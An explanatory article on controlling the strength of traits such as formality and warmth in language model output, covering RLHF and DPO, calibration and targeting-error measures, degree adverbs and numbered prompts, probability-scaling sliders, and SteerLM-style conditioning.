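# Setting how strongly a language model expresses a preference, and what precise control costs in accuracy

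## What does it mean to set the strength of a preference?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model trained only on web pages can write in nearly any manner, but it does not consistently answer questions politely, or at all. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements about which answers are better. This stage, called alignment, gives chat assistants their familiar manner.

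Setting the strength of a preference means choosing how strongly a model's answers show a trait, such as making an email slightly formal or a tutor warm without gushing. Preference strength is how strongly the trait shows on a stated measure, and the requested degree is the level a user or developer asks for, such as 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers have studied the task under several names (smooth control, attribute intensity control, persona dosing), mostly on open models of a few billion parameters. Because of how its training works, ordinary alignment does not provide this kind of control.

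### Why alignment yields one fixed manner

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. Hired labellers wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training loss is

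$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn high reward without drifting too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

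Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution over answers differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly $\pi$ is penalized for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a shortcut, now usually called DPO. The best solution to the problem above has the closed form $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ shows that any aligned model implies a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. So one can fit the language model directly to the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

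Neither method lets the developer specify how strongly the model should express a preference. A smaller $\beta$ gives more of whatever the reward favours, but it doesn't specify a level, and the developer fixes it before training starts. Reward scores don't specify a level either, because only differences between rewards enter the loss. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the shift may even differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2.3 on one prompt need not mean the same as 2.3 on another.

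RLHF and DPO each produce a single set of weights with one habitual manner. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, describe the resulting models as static, capturing an average of desired behaviours that developers can shift only by retraining. "Average" is slightly inaccurate, because Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by how often each would beat the alternatives across all annotators. Suppose seven annotators in ten slightly prefer a formal email and the other three strongly prefer a casual one. The formal email wins 70% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much.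 *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO.

Alignment also makes a model vary less from its usual way of writing. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reviews work showing that RLHF significantly reduces the diversity of outputs, and that the usual objective with a KL penalty can only specify a target with one peak. So the intermediate degrees of a preference that a user might want are often ones the model could express but rarely does.

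### Reaching a target instead of a maximum

Zhang and colleagues put the alternative in one line. Conventional alignment solves

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R(x)],$$

where $R(x)$ scores how strongly a text $x$ shows the trait. (They write $x$ for the whole text.) Control to a chosen degree solves

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{R}(x) - \tau)^2\big],$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the same score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is the requested degree. Overshooting now costs as much as undershooting.

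Their example is an email that should be slightly formal for a colleague and highly formal for an executive. Suppose the colleague's version calls for $\tau = 0.3$ and the model can choose from three drafts. "hey can u send the file" scores 0.05, "Hi Sam, could you send me the file when you have a minute?" scores 0.3, and "I should be most grateful if you would forward the document at your earliest convenience" scores 0.95. Maximising formality picks the third draft. Under the target objective, the squared errors are 0.0625, 0 and 0.4225, so the third draft ranks last. These scores are invented, but the same reversal happens whenever the target is closer to the lowest score the model can produce than to the highest.

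The expected squared error also splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{R} - \tau)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] - \tau\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}).$$

The first part is how far the average of the answers is from the target, and the second is how much single answers vary around that average. If the user wants an email at 0.3 and the model writes half its emails at 0.05 and half at 0.55, the average is 0.3 but none of the emails is what the user wanted. Much of the published evidence concerns only the first part, which matters when interpreting almost any number in this field.

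Reaching a target is still formally maximisation, but of a different reward. One can replace $r$ with $-(\hat{R}-\tau)^2$ and run RLHF as before. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) does something similar. It scores each controlled trait by minus its distance from the requested level, and maximises the traits that the user left free. But a model trained only for $\tau = 0.3$ is still fixed at that target, which is fine for colleagues and wrong for executives. The practical problem is to let users set the degree with each request. The control signal is whatever carries that degree (a prompt, a token, a weight vector, or a coefficient on an edit to the model's internals).

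### Dial, calibrated request, reachable range

Three properties of a control method are easy to confuse. A method has a working dial if raising the setting reliably produces more of the trait. It is calibrated if requesting a strength of 40 produces a strength of about 40. Its reachable range is the set of strengths it can produce on a given model.

A dial setting corresponds to a known strength only after someone has measured how the expressed trait rises with the setting. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Dosing* for a dial that acts on internal activations, which gave them a calibration curve for each model. By these curves, sycophancy of 40 out of 100 requires settings of about 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.11 on Qwen3-8B and 0.30 on Gemma-3-4B.

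The model with the smallest targeting error can also reach the fewest targets. The same team made 28 requests of each model, at four levels of seven traits. Gemma's mean targeting error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.1 for Llama and 6.2 for Qwen, but these figures cover only the requests inside each model's range. Gemma's range included only 14 of the 28 requests, compared with 22 for Llama and 20 for Qwen. A request can fall below a model's range as well as above it. If a method can only add a trait, and a model already shows that trait at 35 with the dial at zero, the method can't bring it down to 20.

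### Scoring the delivered degree

All of this presupposes a score for the trait, and there are several ways to get one.

The most common way to measure the strength of a preference is to use a judge, a second language model that scores answers against a written rubric. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a rubric for each trait and asked for a number from 0 to 100. They then averaged over the numbers it might have printed, weighted by probability, which gives a finer score than the single printed number. They scored coherence with a separate rubric that covers only how intelligible an answer is, so a fluent but false answer can get full marks.

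Judges have their own biases, and calibration can hide them. If a judge scores all text ten points too formal, a calibration curve fitted to its scores will absorb the error, and the system will be accurate according to the judge while readers find its text too casual. It is therefore important to compare judges' scores with people's. Guo and colleagues had humans rescore their Mistral-7B model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on a ten-point scale. GPT-4's overall average was 7.69 and the humans' was 7.56, with GPT-4 slightly higher on all three qualities. This suggests that GPT-4's averages are reliable near the top of the scale. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can distinguish a 4 from a 5, which is necessary for control at intermediate degrees.

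In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) rated sentences by comparing them rather than on an absolute scale. They showed GPT-4 two sentences at a time, asked which was angrier (or happier, or more formal), and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A gap of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance that the higher-rated sentence wins. On the anger scale, "I respect your opinion" is rated about 1289, "I'm quite upset about this" about 1572 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2134. Human choices between pairs of sentences closely matched the predicted percentages over a wide range of gaps, while ratings built from GPT-3.5's choices matched human choices less well. The mathematics is the same as in the reward-model loss, but these ratings are comparable across prompts because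 each new sentence is compared with sentences from one shared library of 300 rated sentences.

Reward models are the cheap option. Zhang and colleagues used a public one, ArmoRM, which predicts ratings on several named attributes and so avoids the problem of the missing zero. But a reward model only approximates people's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted which of two answers a labeller would prefer 72.4% of the time for labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% for others. Those models date from 2022, and part of the shortfall comes from people disagreeing with one another, but a score with that much noise is unreliable for measuring small differences.

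*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed formulas instead of learned scores. It measures reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula and formality by the mix of parts of speech, along with vocabulary diversity and word count. A missed target therefore cannot be a judge model's scoring error. But most traits people care about, such as warmth, have no formula, and the mix of parts of speech is a rather narrow measure of formality.

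### From scores to measures of control

The table shows four requests. The Qwen3-8B column contains real sycophancy results from Jin and colleagues. The results in the other two columns are invented for comparison.

| Requested degree | Qwen3-8B (measured) | Compressed (invented) | Shifted (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.9 | 35 | 35 |
| 40 | 37.1 | 45 | 55 |
| 60 | 56.3 | 55 | 75 |
| 80 | 80.5 | 65 | 95 |
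| Mean targeting error | 3.6 | 10 | 15 |
| Slope | 1.11 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Within 5 points | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Targeting error is the absolute difference between the requested degree and the delivered degree. For Qwen3-8B, the four errors are 7.1, 2.9, 3.7 and 0.5, which average 3.6. The slope is that of the straight line that best fits delivered degree against requested degree. A slope of 1 means that the delivered degree rises by one point for each extra point requested.

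All three columns rise with every request, so all three would pass a test that checks only direction. The shifted system has a perfect slope and the largest error, but its fault is easy to fix, since a user who wants 40 can ask for 25. The compressed system has a smaller error but a more serious fault. Its output is 25 plus half the request, so delivering 80 would take a request of 110, which is off the scale. Relabelling the dial won't help, because the system's range is too narrow. A user would want to know both the error and the slope.

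Each figure in the Qwen3-8B column is also a mean, taken over ten answers to each of ten questions that were not used in the calibration. Jin and colleagues state that the target is this mean and that single answers can miss it. Zhou and colleagues measured both the error of the average at each of ten control levels and the standard deviation of single answers around that average, on a common scale. For GPT-4, with prompts selected to give the best control, the standard deviation exceeded the error of the average on all five traits tested. It was 1.07 against an error of 0.73 on formality, and 1.33 against 0.45 on happiness. So even the best-calibrated model in that study was noticeably less reliable for a single answer than for the average of many.

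Exact-match success rate is the strictest measure, because it counts an answer only if it lands on the requested score. Zhang and colleagues requested five attributes at once, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Their own method on Llama-3.2-3B hit the requested combination in 7.96% of cases, against 5.39% for prompting. These rates are low partly because all five scores had to match. A method that hit each attribute 60% of the time independently would hit all five only about 8% of the time. The summed distance to the target was 2.16, or less than half a point per attribute. But the uncontrolled model's distance was already 2.19, so a method can gain exact hits while getting almost no closer to the target overall. Zhang and colleagues also dropped every case in which the uncontrolled answer already matched the target, so their success rate doesn't show how often the method would have spoiled a matching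 answer.

All the measures so far cover only the requested trait, but a request can also change other traits. Chang and colleagues place the source text, the request and the rewritten text as points in a space with one axis per attribute. They define steering error as the straight-line distance from request to result and split it into two parts. Miscalibration is the miss along the requested direction, as a share of the movement requested. Orthogonality, their term for the side effect, is the movement at right angles to the request, as a share of the actual movement. Suppose a text scores 0.4 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the request is to raise difficulty to 0.7 and leave formality alone. If the rewrite scores 0.6 on both, miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, and orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

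Measured results were close to that last figure. Over 2,048 rewriting requests, Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far sideways as it did forwards. In the Llama 3.1 models, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455 but reduced side effects only a little. Some of the remaining miscalibration is probably due to ambiguity about how much "slightly" means. Requests to make a text harder to read also made it more formal as a side effect. Requests that went against this pattern, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, had a median steering error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it. Low side effects don't prove good control, because a model can avoid them by ignoring the request. In a smaller test, Llama-3.1-8B did this for 13% of the prompts by copying the source unchanged.

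### The alignment tax

None of these measures says whether the answer is any good. The older name for the worry that alignment costs performance is the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction, the model's score on a general test suite before alignment minus its score after. (Some authors, Guo and colleagues among them, use the term for something else, the loss on one alignment goal when training improves another.)

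Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training removed much of the decline, though the model still trailed the original on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD.

Later estimates vary widely. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports a loss of about 15 points of reasoning accuracy in two reasoning models after training them to refuse harmful requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which moves some alignment work into the earlier stage of training on raw text, reports an average loss of 2 to 4 points and almost none on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The effect can also be positive. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made small models worse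 on one set of tests but made models of 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to safety updates that overwrite the weights behind other skills, and list data selection, badly set refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks as further causes, so a single rate seems unlikely.

The tax in this sense compares a model before and after alignment. A control method with adjustable strength allows a finer comparison, because one can measure the accuracy loss (the fall in correct answers on unrelated tasks, in percentage points) at every setting. Tighter control can mean a stronger preference or a narrower tolerance, and either may make answers worse. A request for formality of 90 may reduce accuracy because 90 is far from how the model normally writes. A request for 40, give or take 2, may reduce it more than a request for 40,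 give or take 15, because fewer answers qualify and the best one may not be among them. Raising the strength and measuring benchmark accuracy shows only the first effect. To measure the second, an experiment has to hold the strength fixed and vary the tolerance.

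## Can a model be told in words or numbers how strongly to express a trait?

The simplest way to control how strongly a model expresses a trait is to state the degree in the prompt. This needs no training or access to the model's internals, and it works for any trait that has a name. The prompt can give the degree as an adverb ("slightly formal"), a number ("formality 3 out of 7"), or a number plus a description or sample text for each point on the scale. In most experiments, models get the levels in roughly the right order but don't match the requested amounts.

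### Adverbs of degree

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten adverbs, from "slightly" to "drastically", on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to divide architects' working time among three activities, and each prompt used one of the adverbs to ask for more time on innovation. Because the answers were numbers, the study did not need a judge. With random sampling switched off, the ten adverbs produced only five different median shares for innovation. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to exactly 50% in every run. "Moderately" led to a median of 45%, possibly because the model took the word as a call for restraint, and the five stronger adverbs led to medians of 60%, 65% or 70%.

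The adverb mattered even less when the prompt also stated the current share and that share was already high. When the stated share was 0% or 5%, the stronger adverbs produced shares about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. The gap was 5 points at 50%, and at 75% all ten adverbs produced 80%. At 89%, the model left the share unchanged in 121 of 300 runs; some of the stronger adverbs never produced a change, while the weaker ones always did.

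A request for a "slightly warmer" answer probably has the same two problems. The model may treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same word, and the size of the change may depend on how warm the answer would have been anyway. However, the evidence concerns a share of working time rather than a style, and Tabach ranked the adverbs without checking the ranking against human readers.

### Why a number has no fixed meaning

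When Tabach asked for an exact share, the model set it exactly. This doesn't carry over to style, because a formality of 40 isn't a definite quantity the way 40% of someone's working time is. Training text contains many ratings out of 10 or 100, but the people who wrote them never agreed on a common scale. Ordinary training also doesn't tie the words "formality 40" to texts with a measured formality of 40. A model can infer that 40 is less formal than 60, but it can't determine what this user means by 0 and 100, or whether the steps between them should be even. The same number can therefore produce different degrees of a trait in two models, or in one model on two topics.

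One remedy is to describe each level in the prompt, for example by defining formality 1 as slang with no greeting, 4 as polite but relaxed, and 7 as full titles and no contractions. Another is to include a sample text for each level, such as the three draft emails from the previous section labelled 1, 4 and 7. Samples show the degree directly, and a library of rated sentences like the one Zhou and colleagues built could supply samples with known scores. But samples make the prompt longer, and the model may copy their wording instead of their degree. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) traced 16% of the linguistic patterns in its generated texts to the prompts. It also concluded that asking for a high or low level of a trait makes more sense than asking for a graded one, since most models struggled with subtle differences.

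### Scales with a description at each level

Larger models have done better than that on personality questionnaires. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) combined 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to get nine levels of each trait. For extraversion, these run from "extremely silent" through a neutral middle to "extremely talkative". The models then answered a 300-item personality test. In 11 of 12 models, the average rank correlation between requested level and test score was at least 0.80, where 1 means the scores follow the requested order perfectly. But only the larger models clearly separated the lowest level from the highest. In some of the smaller ones, scores tended to rise with the requested level, but not by much.

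Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC* (short for Specific Attribute Control), used a five-point scale and applied it to sixteen traits in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt names a trait, gives its definition and the requested level, and lists adjectives for each level. Warmth at level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", and at level 5 it is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The model then answers questions about five dimensions of intensity:

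- frequency, or how often the behaviour occurs
- depth, or how much thought and feeling goes into it
- threshold, or how readily something sets it off
- effort, or how much work goes into expressing it
- willingness to do it at all

Each answer is a number from 1 to 5, and the score for a trait is the mean.

In all three models, level 1 lowered the requested trait compared with uninstructed answers, level 3 left it roughly unchanged, and level 5 raised it. An older kind of prompt, which only describes a person who has the trait, did much worse. With it, Claude's score fell on 11 of the 16 traits, including a drop of 2.6 points in warmth from a starting score of 4.9. Warmth had almost no room to rise, but this doesn't explain why it fell so far.

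It is harder to tell how closely the SAC levels matched the requests, because Chittem and colleagues report the change from each model's neutral score instead of the distance from the requested level, and they induced only levels 1, 3 and 5. The results are good evidence that requesting a higher level produces a higher score, but rather weak evidence that the score matches the level requested. A prompt that sets the trait to 5 also asks for an answer between 1 and 5, so a model could appear perfectly controlled just by repeating the number.

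Chittem and colleagues list their reliance on questionnaire answers as a limitation, since a model can describe itself as warm and still write coldly. Serapio-García and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having four of their more capable models write social media posts under the same kind of prompt, and found that the requested personality also showed in the posts.

### Turning a phrase into a slider

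Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, keep the trait in the prompt but take the degree out of it. In their interface, a user selects a phrase such as "in an enthusiastic tone" and turns it into a slider. Before each new token, the system computes the model's probabilities twice, once with the phrase in the prompt ($p_a$) and once without it ($p_0$). It then combines them:

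$$\log p_\lambda(x) = \log p_0(x) + \lambda\,\big[\log p_a(x) - \log p_0(x)\big],$$

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The term in brackets is positive for tokens that the phrase makes more likely and negative for tokens that it makes less likely. At $\lambda = 0$ the phrase has no effect, at $\lambda = 1$ the result is the same as ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate whatever the phrase was doing. The slider has seven positions, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5.

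Suppose that a sentence can end only in a full stop or an exclamation mark, and that the phrase raises the probability of the exclamation mark from 10% at $\lambda = 0$ to 20% at $\lambda = 1$. The probability is then 36% at $\lambda = 2$ and 56% at $\lambda = 3$. These small shifts add up over a text. In one of the team's examples, an announcement begins "Join us for Campus Sustainability Day on April 22nd" at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$ the same sentence ends in an exclamation mark, and at $\lambda = 3$ the post opens with "Get ready to celebrate, connect, and make a difference". The date and the programme stay the same throughout.

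The team compared this method with numbered prompts ("formality: 2/7") on the same model, Qwen3-8B, using 100 writing prompts and 35 style attributes. A judge rated each text from 1 to 7. The table gives the slope of judged intensity against requested intensity, which would ideally be 1.

| Attribute | Numbered prompt | Adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attributes | 0.32 | 0.61 |
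| Settings with one attribute only | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Tense | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Warmth | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Friendly | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Generous | 0.31 | −0.08 |

With a slope of 0.32, raising the request from 1 to 7 raised the judged intensity by only about 1.9 points. If a reader needs a full point to notice a difference, they could distinguish only roughly three of the seven levels. With only one attribute in the prompt, the rise was 2.7 points, still less than half of the six points requested.

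Adjusting the probabilities gave a steeper slope on 30 of the 35 attributes, but numbered prompts did better on warmth, friendliness and generosity, which are among the traits people are most likely to want from an assistant. This may be because the model is already warm by default, so adding the phrase changes the probabilities very little and leaves little for $\lambda$ to amplify. The judge's ratings are also uncertain, because their agreement with human raters on a sample of 126 texts was only moderate (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

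A larger problem is that these slopes were fitted over a much wider range than the actual slider covers. The seven levels in the test ran from $\lambda$ = −10 to 10, with level 4 at zero and level 5 at about 3.3. The intensity rose little beyond level 5, so the team limited the slider to values from 0 to 3. That whole range fits between levels 4 and 5, so a slope fitted over all seven levels gives very little information about how evenly the slider's positions are spaced.

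A small user study gives more direct evidence that the interface helps. Twelve people tried to reproduce target texts with given properties. Their texts met an average of 3.61 out of 4 criteria with the new interface, compared with 3.31 with ordinary chat prompting. This difference doesn't measure fine control, because the interface also included switches and menus, and raters scored each criterion only as met or not met. But sliders accounted for 84% of participants' adjustments in this task, which suggests that people want to set the degree of a property when they can.

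The method needs no training, but prompting alone isn't enough. With one slider, the model has to process three versions of the text for each token, and the system needs access to the token probabilities. A user of an ordinary chat service can't apply it.

### Does the number register inside the model?

If a model responds weakly to "formality 6 out of 7", the number may have no effect inside the model, or its effect may hardly reach the text. To look inside models directly, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked them to copy a sentence word for word while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread, "at intensity 3 out of 4". The written sentence stays the same at every level, so any effect of the number can appear only in the activations, the values the network computes as it processes each token.

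The team found a direction associated with bread by recording a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for a set of unrelated words. They then measured how far the activations extended along that direction while the model copied the sentence, and computed the rank correlation with the requested intensity. The correlation was 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 0.94 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.38 for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the 25 open models, which had between 4 and 744 billion parameters, scored above 0.7. Numbers worked more consistently across models than the adverb "intensely".

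So in many models a requested level produces an ordered internal change. But the measure doesn't capture the size of the steps, and the team read each model at the layer where the order was clearest. Bread is a topic, and a style may behave differently. Qwen3-8B, the model in the slider experiment, was not among the 25. The results make it less likely that numbered prompts fail because the number has no internal effect, but they don't rule it out.

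In most families, newer models scored lower overall on controlling their activations. The overall score combines the intensity test with five others. Some families also declined on the intensity test alone. Gemma fell from 1.00 in version 2 (9B) to 0.94 in version 3 (27B) and 0.70 in version 4 (31B), while GLM rose and then fell. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may have caused the decline, or that the control has moved into forms their measure misses. In either case, a scale that works on one model needs to be tested again on its successor.

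### What else a prompt changes

A common argument for prompting is that it leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, and the questionnaire studies give this some support. The median openness of Flan-PaLMChilla, a 62-billion-parameter model, stayed near 3 on the five-point scale when Serapio-García and colleagues changed its other four traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted more than openness did, but less than when the prompt targeted them. In the SAC experiments, raising warmth lowered reserve and distrust. Chittem and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a coherent picture of personality, but they also told the models in the prompt that adjusting one trait might affect others, which may have caused some of the change.

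Measurements of written text are less favourable. Chang and colleagues, whose rewriting test showed large side effects, tried several ways of wording the request for Llama-3.1-8B. The wording that came closest to the requested amount added specific instructions on how to change each attribute and dropped the sentence telling the model to change nothing else. It cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe across the prompting strategies.

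A prompt alone seldom makes the model match the requested strength closely, but choosing the best of several answers helps. When Chang's team had the 8-billion-parameter model generate four rewrites and kept the one closest to the request, the median steering error was 0.404, lower than for single answers from any model they tested, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. However, each doubling of the number of rewrites lowered the error by at most 0.031, and picking the best one requires a reliable score for the trait.

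### The warmth setting in ChatGPT

Prompting makes most sense where a few broad levels are enough. ChatGPT, the best-known consumer product, offers three. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since December 19, 2025 users have been able to set its warmth, its enthusiasm, and its use of emojis, headers and lists to "more", "default" or "less". The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred sliders.

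OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how each position should change an answer about preparing for a job interview. The warmer version opens with "You've got this", and the cooler one gives similar advice in a neutral tone. The cooler setting is meant to keep answers as long and complete as before, so OpenAI is trying to separate warmth from helpfulness. But the page gives only examples of the positions, without a measured degree for any of them.

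OpenAI doesn't explain there how the settings work. They may well add instructions to the system prompt, the text that a service places before the user's first message, since OpenAI updated that prompt to change the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant on January 22, 2026. That update made the model more conversational, and another on February 10 made its tone more measured. "More" and "less" are relative to the default, so a user who chose "more warm" in December could have been getting a different degree of warmth by February without changing the setting.

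## How is a model trained to take the requested degree as an input?

Fine-tuning can tie a number in a prompt to a measured degree of a trait, which ordinary training doesn't do. In a method called conditioning, the developer scores each training answer for each trait, writes the scores into the input, and trains the model to produce the answer from the question and the scores. A user can then enter whatever scores they want.

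### Learning from scored answers

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, applied the idea to chat models at the chipmaker NVIDIA, using one of the company's own models with 43 billion parameters and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train a scorer. The team took 48,800 conversations in which volunteers had rated every answer, kept seven of the rated attributes (quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness), and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. The scorer learns to predict these numbers from a question and an answer.
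2. Let the scorer label more data, including 348,600 conversations that had no such ratings.
3. Train the model to write each answer given the question and the scores.
4. Have the model write new answers with quality set to 9, score them, and train on them as well.

In step 4, the team trained the model on the scores the new answers received, which could differ from the scores requested. If a request for humour 9 produced a text that scored 4, the text became an example of humour 4.

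Suppose one training question is "What's a good way to spend a rainy Sunday?" and the answer is "Build a blanket fort and declare independence." The scorer gives it 6 for quality and 8 for humour. The model's input is then the question followed by a line such as `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:8,creativity:4,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

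where $x$ is the question, $v$ the line of scores, and $y_t$ the next token of the answer. This is ordinary next-token training with a longer input.

Now suppose the data contains a second answer to the same question just as often: "Read, cook something slow and phone a friend", with a humour score of 1. Without using the scores, a model can at best give each answer a probability of 50%, for an average loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If it uses the humour score, it can give nearly 100% to the answer whose score is in the input, which brings the loss close to zero. So training pushes the model to use the scores, but only as far as they help predict the answer beyond what the question already provides. If every funny answer in the data followed a request for a joke, the humour score would add almost nothing, and training would do little to teach the model to use it.

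### Good answers, weak dials

Putting scores in the input made SteerLM's answers much better. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 varied questions, and Dong and colleagues expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's. Fine-tuning the 43-billion-parameter model without scores gave 79.7%. Adding the volunteers' ratings to the input raised this to 96.2%, and the full recipe reached 104.2%. Scores probably help because they mark bad answers as bad, so the model can learn from those answers without imitating them when the user asks for a 9. Human raters also ranked the model above ChatGPT-3.5, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The team ran all these tests with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0, so the results don't show how turning up humour affects quality.

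The evidence for control is weaker. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the team set toxicity to 0, 3, 6 and 9 and measured the answers with a toxicity classifier that scores from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. They rose with the setting, but only by 0.04 in total, and more than half of that increase came between 0 and 3. The team tested humour on two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model replied "I don't know any jokes" at settings up to 6 and told one at 9, so the setting acted as an on/off switch on that prompt. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, added a reminder to brush one's teeth at 6, and replied "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

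*HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies a gap in the training that may explain this. The loss depends on how probable the model makes the training answers. Nothing in it checks whether the model's own answers would receive the requested scores. The revised method, SteerLM 2.0, starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y).$$

An ideal model would write an answer $y$ with probability proportional to how plausible $y$ is for the question times the probability that the scorer gives it the requested scores $a$. The revised training samples several answers from the original SteerLM model and uses a KL divergence loss to bring the new model closer to this ideal.

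Errors in the scorer probably narrow the range too. A noisy scorer gives a 9 to some answers that deserve a 7, so a model that perfectly imitates the answers rated 9 will average less than 9.

The supervised loss also has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) trained its own version of SteerLM for dialogue and found that it drifted far from the starting model and had very high perplexity, meaning that a reference model assigned its text very low probability. That version obtained both its scores and its training answers differently from the original, so the original may not have this problem.

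### A weight is not a level

Two methods from 2024 replaced the 0-to-9 ratings with other control signals. One of them, *Rewards-in-Context*, uses target rewards. It scores each training answer with several reward models, rescales each reward by its mean and standard deviation over the dataset, and writes the results into the prompt, labeled by reward model. It then fine-tunes Llama 2-7B on these prompts without reinforcement learning. A target of 1.5 therefore means a reward 1.5 standard deviations above the dataset's average. Users can instead state how much each objective matters, and the method converts this into target rewards.

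*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) introduced Directional Preference Alignment. Its control signal is a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each reward, whose squares sum to 1. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, the objective is to maximise 0.8 times the helpfulness reward minus 0.6 times the verbosity reward, and the model's answers become less verbose.

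Unlike a target level, which specifies how much of an attribute the answer should have, a weight specifies how much of one attribute to trade for another. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, an extra unit of verbosity is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.75 units of helpfulness. Extra length rarely adds that much when the question is about resetting a password, but often does when it is about the causes of the First World War, so the same weights will give a short answer to the first question and a long answer to the second.

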